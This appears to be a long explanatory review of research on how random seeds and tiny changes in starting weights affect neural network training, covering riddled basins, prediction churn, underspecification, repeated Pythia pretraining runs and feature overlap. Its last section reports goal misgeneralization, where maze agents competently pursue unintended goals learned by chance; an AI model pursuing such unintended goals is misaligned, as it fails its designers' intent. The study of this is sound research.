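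Ly and Gong (2025) propose in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* that riddled basins are the common cause of irreproducible training. Their first evidence comes from a four-weight network with two hidden neurons, each with one incoming and one outgoing weight. The activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output, is odd, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output.

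Because the neurons are symmetric, the four-dimensional space of weights contains planes that a run never leaves if it starts on them. One is $w_1 = w_2$, because neurons that start with the same weights stay identical. Another is $w_1 = -w_2$, because flipping the signs of both weights of a neuron leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. With a suitable learning rate, most runs that start elsewhere are drawn towards one of these planes, and some diverge to infinity.

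Riddling requires such a system to have an invariant plane, or a higher-dimensional equivalent, that runs starting on it never leave. Motion within the plane must be chaotic, and on average it must pull in a positive volume of starting points from outside. The chaotic motion must also contain rare repeating cycles near which the pull reverses, so that a run slightly off the plane moves further away. The system must also have another attractor that the escaping runs can reach.

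Together these conditions leave holes throughout the basin. A run that passes close enough to one of the unstable cycles is pushed off the plane and ends elsewhere. Chaotic paths go everywhere on the attractor, so every point on it has another nearby whose path later passes close to one of these cycles. Each of these nearby points has a thin wedge of starting points attached to it from which runs escape, and these wedges form the holes in the basin.

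To measure the exponent, Ly and Gong drew 10,000 pairs of nearby starts for each value of $\varepsilon$ and trained every network for 1,000 epochs. They have revised the figures for this small model between versions of the paper, and the version of November 2026 gives $\varphi \approx 0.080$. To halve the chance of a different outcome, one has to shrink $\varepsilon$ by a factor of

$$2^{1/\varphi} = 2^{12.5} \approx 5{,}800$$

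Reducing the chance from 20% to 10% requires knowing the starting weights 5,800 times more precisely. Reducing it from 20% to 2% requires about three trillion times the precision. The next table compares this with the boundaries described earlier.

| Boundary or basin | Exponent $\varphi$ | Extra precision needed to halve the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary | 1 | 2 times |
| Fractal boundary in a plane, dimension 1.17 | 0.83 | 2.3 times |
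| Fractal boundary in a plane, dimension 1.55 | 0.45 | 4.7 times |
| Four-weight network | 0.08 | 5,800 times |
| Fractal boundary in a plane, dimension 1.98 | 0.02 | $10^{15}$ times |

The last row shows that an ordinary fractal boundary can make prediction harder in practice than a riddled basin does. A low exponent means that more precision helps little, but it does not show which geometry is responsible.

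Ly and Gong write that with riddling, "no increase in precision offers recourse". This is right about certainty, since every finite error leaves some chance of a different outcome, but too strong about probability. The exponent in their own small model is above zero, so the chance falls as precision rises. It must eventually approach zero in any system whose basins have well-defined volumes because, by Lebesgue's density theorem, the basin almost completely fills any small enough neighbourhood of almost every point in it. A riddled basin can make the chance fall too slowly for any achievable precision to help, but that is a practical limit rather than one in principle.

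### The test on deeper networks

Proving that a real network has riddled basins would mean checking these conditions in a space of thousands or millions of dimensions. Ly and Gong instead looked for signs of riddled basins. Their main example is a 12-layer version of the VGG image network, cut down to 12,036 weights so that they could train tens of thousands of copies. It learns to classify MNIST digits with half the training labels deliberately wrong. The false labels make the task harder and speed up a process in which some neurons lose all their weights. A typical network still classifies about 98% of the test digits correctly.

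The network's activation function is also odd, so a neuron whose weights have all reached zero stays at zero. Each set of these vanished neurons corresponds to an invariant subspace, like the planes in the small model. Ly and Gong count two runs as having different outcomes if different neurons have vanished after 30 epochs. On a flat slice through the space of starting weights, a 255 by 255 grid of starting points led to 1,772 different outcomes. When they magnified a small part of the slice, the outcomes were still thoroughly mixed.

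They then picked a start in that part. For each of many alteration sizes, they trained 1,000 networks from slightly altered copies of that start, always with the batches in the same order. The exponent was $0.000 \pm 0.002$ on a GPU and exactly the same on a deterministic CPU, so rounding noise during training can't explain it. When the alteration was a single flipped bit, 47.7% of pairs still reached different destinations, about as many as with much larger alterations.

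Riddling would produce an exponent this close to zero, but so would a sufficiently crumpled ordinary boundary. No measurement with a margin of error can distinguish zero from a very small positive number, and the computer's precision limits how small a difference Ly and Gong can test. They therefore describe their results as signatures consistent with riddling, and riddling itself as a "candidate organizing principle".

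They also argue that riddling explains why networks become less sensitive during training but never completely insensitive. An ordinary basin fills all the space near its attractor, so small disturbances would not dislodge a run that had come close enough, but a riddled basin has holes right up to the attractor. Summers and Dinneen did find lasting sensitivity. When they switched on the noise only after 50 of 500 epochs, final accuracy varied nearly as much as with noise from the start. By contrast, when Kwok and colleagues disturbed a run once, halfway through training, only quite large disturbances still produced a loss barrier. The two experiments measure different things, and neither tests whether the basins have holes.

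### How different the destinations are

Each destination in the VGG experiment is a list of the neurons that vanished. Many of these lists may describe networks that compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the 1,772 destinations are not 1,772 different ways of classifying digits. Nor is the 47.7% the probability that a tiny error changes what the network does.

Ly and Gong recognise the problem and measure behaviour separately. They define a second exponent, $\varphi_f$, by replacing the chance of a different destination with the average churn between two networks:

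$$\text{churn}(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\varphi_f}$$

This exponent was $0.00 \pm 0.01$. Churn stayed at about 2.9% however close together the networks started, and 31 other measures of similarity gave consistent results. So greater precision does not make the networks behave more similarly either, at least over the range tested.

But the networks behaved similarly anyway. Two networks from almost identical starts give the same answer on about 97% of the images. The networks on the grid averaged 97.6% accuracy, excluding those that could only guess because their weights had all shrunk to zero. Two networks with that accuracy can disagree on at most about 5% of the test images. The unpredictable part is mostly which difficult digits a network gets wrong.

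The result also holds with correct labels. Churn averaged 3.5% and hardly fell as the difference between starting points shrank by a factor of a million. At the very smallest differences, churn dropped suddenly to zero, which Ly and Gong attribute to floating-point error. They report similar signatures in ResNets and with other optimisers and activation functions.

The largest disagreement came from BERT, a pretrained language model. Ly and Gong fine-tuned it to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, then started pairs of further training runs from the fine-tuned weights. At a learning rate close to the best one, the pairs disagreed on 27% of reviews on average, and starting them ten billion times closer together did not reduce the disagreement. Because there are only two possible answers, one network is wrong whenever a pair disagrees, so the average error rate must be at least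 13.5%. The 27% average could reflect moderate disagreement in every pair or some runs that went badly wrong. In both cases, the 97% agreement on digits does not guarantee similar agreement on other tasks, and starting from pretrained weights does not always protect against the effects of tiny changes.

These results further support step 1 of the argument from randomness, that small differences change which solution a run reaches. Their support for step 2, that the solutions behave differently, ranges from slight on the digits to substantial on the reviews. The experiments don't test values, because a classifier with a fixed set of labels can't refuse or pursue anything.

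### The learning rate and the price of reproducibility

Ly and Gong could make nearly all of this unpredictability disappear by lowering the learning rate. A simplified case shows why. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$, one step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between two runs by

$$1 - \eta h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $h = 10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the factor is 0.5 and the difference halves at each step. With $\eta = 0.25$ it is −1.5, so the runs overshoot the bottom and land further apart than before. The difference grows whenever $\eta h$ is more than 2. It also grows at any learning rate if the curvature is negative, as on the top of a ridge, but more slowly when steps are small.

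In a perfect bowl, overshooting would continue without limit. A real network's loss curves differently in different places, so a run can bounce around for a long time without diverging, and this is when chaos can arise. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows this mathematically for matrix factorization, the task of finding matrices whose product matches a given one. Arbitrarily small changes to the starting point can lead to substantially different outcomes when the step size is just below the largest at which training still converges. Training is stable at smaller step sizes. The paper also reports chaos in experiments with deep networks trained on real data.

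In Ly and Gong's four-weight network, riddling depends on the learning rate. At 0.1 there is none. At 1 the map of outcomes has both solid and riddled areas, and at 2.7 the basins are fully riddled. At 3, runs behave chaotically for a time, and the whole region is riddled with starting points that eventually diverge.

The difficulty is that the best learning rates are often in the unpredictable range. For the VGG network with false labels, a rate of 0.1 gave the best generalisation by the measures Ly and Gong used, and also the near-zero exponents. At 0.001, runs from nearby starts gave nearly identical networks, but training went worse. BERT's churn fell from 27% to 0.1% when the learning rate was 500 times lower, again with worse performance. (At such a low rate the weights can't move far, so two networks that start almost identical have little opportunity to become different.)

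They found this trade-off in most of the setups they tested, but not in the VGG network trained on correct labels, so it can't be a law of training. A low learning rate also doesn't remove the influence of chance. It makes nearby starting weights lead to similar networks, but a new seed gives starting weights that are far from the old ones. Das and colleagues found that low learning rates preserve the effect of the starting weights for longest. This helps developers because the result depends more on the initialisation, which a seed fixes, and less on rounding errors, which a seed doesn't control.

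Summers and Dinneen reduced churn without giving up performance by averaging the predictions of several networks. For ResNet-14, averaging two networks raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Two separately trained averages of 20 networks gave different predictions on 2.0% of images, compared with 10.7% for single networks, but training 20 networks takes 20 times as much computation as training one. Another method lowers the learning rate to zero five times during a single run, saves the network each time, and averages the predictions of the five saved networks. This cut disagreement to 6.1% with no extra training. Averaging over flipped and cropped copies of each test image as well cut it to 4.6%.

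Ly and Gong suggest another remedy that follows specifically from their theory. If symmetry between neurons creates the invariant subspaces, removing it should make training more reproducible even at a high learning rate. Earlier work found that removing symmetries makes the result depend less on the initialisation. Nobody has yet established what the basins look like afterwards, because researchers can no longer identify them by looking for matching or vanished neurons.

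### When the start is known exactly

All of these limits apply to someone who knows the starting weights only approximately. A real network's starting weights are a finite list of numbers in a computer's memory, so a developer can know them exactly and, on a deterministic machine, repeat the run exactly. The outcome is therefore not random even when there is riddling, but the result of one run is little help in predicting another that starts from very slightly different weights. There may be no quicker way to find out how the second run ends than to train that network too.

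In some idealised systems with riddled basins, questions about where a path ends can even be undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers all of them correctly. Ly and Gong mention this work but do not show that it applies to neural networks. If a training run has a fixed number of steps on a finite machine, a computer can always find the outcome by carrying out the run.

Proportions also remain predictable. Close to 48% of pairs reached different destinations at every scale Ly and Gong tried, and the accuracy of the networks that learned the task had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. Even without knowing which neurons would vanish in the next run, someone could say how well the network would probably read digits.

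## How much networks from different seeds differ in what they do

Step 2 of the argument from randomness is that the solutions different runs reach also behave differently. Two runs of the same image classifier can end with test scores more than a percentage point apart. This gap is not clear evidence for step 2, because it may only reflect which images happened to be in the test.

### Lucky seeds

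For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs, the networks labelled 94.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then scored each network separately on two halves of the test set to check whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other, as they should if some seeds produced better networks. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points.

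Most of the spread in scores therefore comes from the limited size of the test. Each run gets some borderline images right and others wrong, and the total varies as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If a run's errors on different images are independent of one another, the variance of its error rate on $n$ images is

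$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The simplest case is a test in which every image is equally hard. With an error rate of 6% on 10,000 images, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 percentage points. Jordan measured only 0.15 points, because real images are not equally hard, and this simple version overstates the variance about 2.5 times. Suppose instead that every network gets 8,800 of the images right and has an even chance on each of the other 1,200. The average error rate is still 6%, but the standard deviation drops to 0.17 points, since only the 1,200 borderline images add any variation.

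The assumption of independent errors fits fully trained networks well. For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks should get both right, and 21.83% did.

When the measured variance is larger than the formula predicts, the excess estimates how much the networks vary in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. After 4 epochs of training, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points, and Jordan measured 0.56. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is therefore $\sqrt{0.56^2 - 0.22^2} \approx 0.52$ points, so some networks are better than others at that stage. After 64 epochs, when the networks are fully trained, the same method gives only 0.03 points, so trying many seeds and keeping the network with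 the best test score barely improves true accuracy.

Jordan also argues that some variation in test scores is inevitable, because networks from the same setup tend to be calibrated as a group. Of the images that 30 to 40% of the networks call a cat, about 30 to 40% are cats. Take a task with two classes, and a kind of image that a share $q$ of the networks call a cat. If the group is calibrated, a share $q$ of those images are cats, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance of its answer on any one of those images is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. Over a test set of $n$ images, the variance of the score is therefore about

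$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

plus any variance in true accuracy. A group of calibrated networks that makes errors has to vary in its scores. The formula closely predicted the spread in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10, although why training produces calibrated groups is still largely a mystery.

### Equal scores and different answers

The same reasoning shows how often networks with equal scores can disagree. In the example above, two networks that each get 94% right will disagree on about half of the 1,200 borderline images, or 6% of the test set. More generally, two networks from a calibrated group disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, the same as their error rate. When Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from different seeds for 128 epochs, the networks in each pair disagreed on 5.19% of the images, close to the 5.6% error rate after 64 epochs.

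Jordan calls the variation between runs harmless, which is right if only the average score matters. But for someone whose photograph is borderline, the seed determines the network's answer. Most of the differences between runs in Ly and Gong's digit classifiers were also in borderline cases.

Some training choices make the true accuracy more predictable. A learning rate of 0.5 gave Jordan's networks both their highest accuracy and their smallest spread. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but multiplied the estimated variance in true accuracy by five. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that keeps true accuracy stable. Ly and Gong often found the best learning rates in the range where it is unpredictable which solution a run reaches. This is compatible with Jordan's result, which concerns how good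 the solution is. Data augmentation also seems to help. Removing it lowered average accuracy to about 87.5%, as did removing 80% of the training images, but the networks without augmentation varied more than 3.5 times as much as those trained on fewer images.

Fine-tuning can be an exception even on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, nearly all of it because the test set was small. The estimated standard deviation of its true accuracy was 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were worse than others. A developer who fine-tunes a model like the larger one several times and keeps the best run gets a better model.

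### Unfamiliar images

The results above all use test data from the same source as the training data. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and tested them on other image sets. The true standard deviation was 0.03 points on ImageNet's own test images and 0.07 on a newer set modeled on them. It rose to 0.18 on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, and to 0.26 on a set of sketches. These values are still small, but the variance on sketches is 58 times the variance on ImageNet's own test images. A seed that did well on sketches was no more likely to do well on ObjectNet.

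D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general explanation for these differences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training setup is underspecified, meaning that many networks do equally well on data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary choices such as the seed therefore determine which of these networks training produces and how well it does on data from other sources.

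They distinguish this from a more familiar kind of failure, in which a network scores better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole they believe to be cancerous, and one network trained on such photographs relied heavily on the ink. Networks from every seed should share that defect, because using the ink raises the score. In cases of underspecification, the right rule would score just as well as the wrong one, and networks from different seeds have different defects.

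D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, varying the seed and how they initialised the new final layer. They tested all the networks on ObjectNet and on heavily distorted copies of the ImageNet test images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across networks in percentage points.

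| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undistorted | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

Luck with individual images can't explain the largest of these figures. ImageNet has 50,000 test images, and at 19.7% accuracy, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Some of the networks are therefore better than others at recognising pixelated objects. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a network's accuracy on undistorted images and its accuracy on any of the distorted sets, or between its accuracy on one kind of distortion and on another.

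On ObjectNet the average scores are close together, but the answers are not. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test and on 51% of ObjectNet. For BiT the figures were 6% and 25%, so better pretraining reduced the disagreement without removing it. (The ResNets got three-quarters of the ObjectNet images wrong, and two networks that are both lost can easily pick different wrong labels.)

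The same thing happened with medical models intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, differing only in the random starting weights for fine-tuning. Two networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities on photographs from the four camera types in the training data, but their reliability differed on photographs from a fifth type. Ten networks for diagnosing skin conditions gave weaker evidence, because their accuracies varied no more than chance would predict for three of the four skin types tested.

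### Different rules from the same data

Researchers can write sentences on which two rules give opposite answers, so language tests can show what the networks learned differently, which a spread in accuracy on blurred photographs can't.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs shared BERT's pretrained weights and differed only in the data order and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

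All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new pairs from the same collection. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. There were 6,526 pairs that every model got right and 526 that every model got wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which detects reliance on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This usually works, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, a model that always used the shortcut would score 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. The 100 models scored from 0% to 66.2%.

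This is clearer evidence for step 2 than the image results, because the models differ in how far they follow a rule that a person can state. Tiny random differences settled whether word order matters, because the training data did not. But even the best runs were only modestly better than guessing. The seed also had a large effect on only one of HANS's six main categories of sentence pair, in which the two sentences share their words but the first does not imply the second. The models were reasonably consistent on the other five.

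McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that a network with few built-in biases is equally likely to reach. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested something close to this by measuring the loss barriers between the same 100 models. They found little or no barrier between models that did well on the word-order sentences, or between models that did badly, but large barriers between the two groups. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, on which both groups do about equally well.

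Juneja and colleagues defined a more sensitive measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The loss never rises above its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But in the middle stretch it rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and falls back, so the convexity gap is 0.2. They grouped the models by this measure and found two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tend to use shortcuts that take some sentence structure into account, while those in the smaller one treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

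Li and Shen showed that a barrier between language models can come entirely from the way they store what they have learned, so the barriers alone would be weak evidence that the models behave differently. Here, a separate test of behaviour gives much the same grouping. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the two groupings as essentially equivalent. That slightly overstates the match, since models near the edge of a cluster behave somewhat like those in the other one, and the clusters also differ in their ordinary test scores. But Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in two further tasks. In one, which required models to recognise duplicate questions, the clusters differed in how they handled sentences with rearranged words.

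More training might have moved the word-counting models into the other cluster. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted into the larger one late in training, but models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly settled in it. A run's final rule may therefore be detectable well before training ends, so developers could stop an unpromising run early even if they could not have predicted its outcome from the seed.

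### Fifty pretraining runs

For a long time, almost nobody had pretrained the same language model often enough to measure the effect of the seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for five small sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million weights. Together with existing runs, theirs made ten seeds per size, or 50 runs in all. Each run took 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens of English text, and the seed changed both the initialisation and the order of the data.

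At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose at about the same time and to about the same level with nearly every seed. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had suddenly jumped during training.

The answers were much less alike than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

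$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5 between seeds. If four answers are equally common, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means that the models agree on 62.5% of the questions. They differ on more than a third, probably in part because models this small often have to guess.

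Van der Wal and colleagues described each saved checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance, and used a standard statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs skipped one state and later fell back to an earlier one, and they departed from the usual order long before their scores dropped. The researchers could also identify these two runs, which trained models with 410 million weights, using states worked out from models with 31, 70 or 160 million. But predicting final accuracy reliably required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time most of the training budget had been spent.

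### When models grow apart and alike

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because a small change in probability can flip an answer and a large one can leave it the same. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities themselves. If two models give the next token $s$ probabilities $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

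$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero if they give every token the same probability. If one model gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20%, and the other gives each 50%, the KL divergence of the first from the second is about 0.19 nats.

Fehlauer and colleagues used five of the ten seeds at each size of Pythia and averaged this divergence over 4,662 tokens. The models went through four phases with approximate boundaries.

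| Training steps | What the models are learning | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little, and every token is still about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | How to use it better | Rises slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

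The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the models got better at predicting real text even as their predictions diverged from one another. This can happen because models can improve on different tokens. For example, one might have just learned to copy names from earlier in a passage, while another has just learned to match verbs to their subjects.

In the last phase, the larger models became similar again faster than the smaller ones, even though the five runs at the largest size included one of the two outliers. The smallest models differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. If the trend continues, the predictions of the far larger models behind current chatbots should vary less from seed to seed, but that is a long way to extrapolate from models with at most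 410 million weights.

Models from different seeds ended up giving similar probabilities to common words and to function words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they were before training, when they gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Models can therefore agree well on average and still disagree about the unusual words that carry much of a text's meaning.

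### Spread in loss and benchmark scores

The average loss is the most predictable result of a pretraining run. Kim and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on the same 200 million tokens and used the results to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. The estimate was 3.43, and it varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. A difference of 0.02 in loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about 2% more or less probability.

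Benchmark scores vary more. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that a new initialisation or data order could change accuracy by 2 to 4%. He concludes that many published comparisons at this scale are unreliable, because the improvements they report are no larger than this variation. His models also did no better than guessing on simple questions that combine two facts. Guessing makes scores noisier, so the spread may partly reflect the models' limited ability.

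A single run also varies from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that, for models with a billion weights, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of training. They also trained ten such models that differed only in initialisation and ten that differed only in data order. The benchmarks where scores varied most between seeds were mostly those where scores also varied most near the end of a single run. A gap of a point or two between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the two models learned different things, since stopping one of them a little earlier could have produced a similar gap.

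Kim and colleagues found better evidence by averaging the outputs of models trained from different seeds. Averaging three models with 300 million weights each gave a lower loss than 3.43, the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size. As the number of models grew, the loss approached 3.34. As with Kwok and colleagues' averaged ResNets, the improvement means that the runs did not all learn the same thing. Varying only the data order or only the initialisation gave most of the benefit.

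One possible explanation is that the data contain several useful clues to the same answer, and each run learns to rely on some of them. This is more likely when data are scarce, as they were here, with the models going through the same text 8 or 16 times. But a single network can hold most of what the different runs learn. Kim and colleagues trained one model of the same size to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

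### A mistake that every run makes

Runs can also share specific behaviour. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracks how Pythia models learn to complete sentences like "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ball to". The right continuation is Anna, the name that appears only once. Before training, models choose between the two names at random. Early in training they get worse, because they prefer the repeated name, and by the end they nearly always choose correctly. The official model with 160 million weights chose correctly only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000. Its overall loss was falling steadily, so the usual training charts would not have shown the problem.

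Dahiya and Blondin checked nine further runs of this model from PolyPythias, each with a different seed, data order or initialisation. All nine went through the same stage, and their lowest accuracy averaged 27.7%. Related reversals appeared in other sizes of Pythia, in two runs of GPT-2 and in OLMo.

The cause is the order in which the model learns two operations. Some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, learn early to copy names that have already appeared, which favours the name that appears twice. Another head later learns to suppress the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin put that head's weights from the finished model into the early one, they got 35 to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. Copying is useful in all kinds of text, which may be why models from every seed learn it first.

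Someone who had seen nine runs could have forecast this stage in the tenth without knowing its seed. In another example, *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* followed the loss on each of a million tokens across five pretraining runs. The loss on many tokens suddenly rose or fell, and these changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run.

### Do the runs learn the same features?

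These models are also similar internally, at least at a coarse level. Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read information such as parts of speech, names and sentiment from the internal activity of the Pythia models. At a given size, the classifiers did about equally well for different seeds and improved at the same points in training. So the models hold similar information, but they may store or use it differently. Dahiya and Blondin, for instance, traced the early preference for repeated names to 21 of 144 attention heads in the official model and 12 of 144 in a version they trained separately.

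Finer comparisons often use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features. Researchers can train one autoencoder on each of two models and count the features they share, but that count also depends on the autoencoders' own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the autoencoder's seed. They counted a feature as shared if its weights in the two autoencoders were closely similar. The two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and 42% for a small Pythia model.

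Many of the features that appeared in only one autoencoder had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated names of countries in legal citations. Even with nine autoencoders for the same small model, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that people should not treat its output as a complete list of the features the model uses. Older types of autoencoder and smaller autoencoders were more consistent.

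If autoencoders for two differently seeded models share 30% of their features, the models could therefore still be identical. Only an overlap well below that between autoencoders for a single model would suggest that the models differ. The same caution applies to claims about what post-training changes inside a model. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) criticises recent studies for not comparing such changes with the variation between repeated training runs. In one case it cites, 146 features passed a strict statistical test, but the feature with the strongest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

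## Goals, refusals and biases across training runs

Step 3 of the argument from randomness is that the differences between runs extend to values. To test this, researchers need models that choose, refuse or favour something, and must check whether each model does so consistently in many situations. They must also repeat the training many times, so most of the evidence comes from small systems.

### Maze agents that pursue different objects

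The maze test that separates colour from shape comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent reliably went to the gem. If the designer wanted an agent that finds lines, this is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) simplified the maze, which cut each training run from 40 hours of GPU time to about 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent then faced 1,000 new mazes with two objects. Trained agents reached one of the objects in 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random.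 Because agents sometimes step on one object by accident on the way to the other, Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups were as skilled as before, and equally capable agents had learned different goals by chance.

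An agent's apparent preference for shape largely results from how it detects colour. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line on a black background shows up in both the red and green grids, and an agent can find it using either. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid detects both objects and can choose the one shaped like its old goal.

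Both kinds of agent earn the same reward during training, so the task is underspecified and the choice of grid depends on chance. Presumably the starting weights make a network slightly more responsive to one grid, and the first rewards then strengthen that response.

Other details of the setup can also make some outcomes more likely. The original mazes had textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the three grids. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The agents split roughly evenly when offered a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the grid does not fully explain the agents' choices.

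Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They searched the results for unusual agents, so finding some is not surprising, and a single case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Still, a developer who tested ten or twenty seeds would probably not have seen this behaviour, and could not have ruled it out for the next seed.

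For these preferences to count as values, they should also hold together in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 maze agents that had trained to reach different objects. They put each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score $s$ for each object should be enough to predict its choices:

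$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an object that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices on the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.7% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required the agent to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

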